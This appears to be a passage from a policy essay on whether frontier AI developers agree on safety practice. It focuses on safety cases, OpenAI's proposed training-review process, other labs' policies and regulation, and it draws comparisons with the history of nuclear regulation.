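Developers may also come to agree on what they should do. The most promising candidate for an agreed practice is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too, when deciding whether to develop a system as well as whether to release it.

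OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, would give an assessor a good deal to check. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

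If Larkfield adopted these guidelines, an assessor could find that it had started a run without a dissent report, or that whoever wrote the report worked for the person who wanted the run. Either would be a failing by Larkfield's own rules, and several such failings might form a pattern. But the assessor still couldn't say whether a well-documented case was convincing. Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also extend the vetoes beyond senior managers to the board and technical staff.

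OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. This is quick progress on what had been an aspiration, though it is OpenAI's own account.

Other developers agree in part. Anthropic's new policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds, which is close to a safety case, but Anthropic won't promise to do so itself regardless of what its rivals do. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* reports that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned to have its internal councils review a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. The companies broadly accept that someone should review the risks before they go ahead, but they differ on when the review should happen and whether the reviewer can stop them.

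Agreement on safe practice can also weaken. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development. An assessor who had treated this as settled practice would have had to reconsider when Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt.

Official rules are less demanding than OpenAI's guidelines. The EU code and the state laws require developers to have a framework for managing risk, but none requires them to get a safety case approved before training. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a further OpenAI proposal that would require developers to demonstrate their safeguards at a series of shared thresholds. OpenAI has not said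 where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

### Whether engineering codes had to come first

Nuclear regulators had engineering standards long before the NRC's 1989 policy statement mentioned safety culture. American engineers published a code for nuclear pressure vessels in 1963, and the government adopted general design criteria for power reactors in 1971.

The codes made the later work on culture much easier, because inspectors could identify a failing before arguing about its cause. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, wants AI companies to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. But he says that controlling autonomous systems will take "new science", and until that science exists, an inspector can't fault a company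 for failing to apply it.

Still, regulators took up culture after the technical codes largely because of Chernobyl and the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, not because the codes were complete. The expectation that operators stay awake did not depend on having a code for pressure vessels. Congress protected nuclear workers from retaliation in 1978, eight years before anyone used the term "safety culture".

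Even earlier, in 1956, the safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, said they lacked the information to be sure that a new type of reactor could run at its planned site in Michigan without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the advice from the public. An assessor could have criticized how the commission treated its advisers without knowing whether the design was safe. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the cause was a loose piece of metal that blocked the coolant, so the accident doesn't prove that the advisers' doubts were correct.
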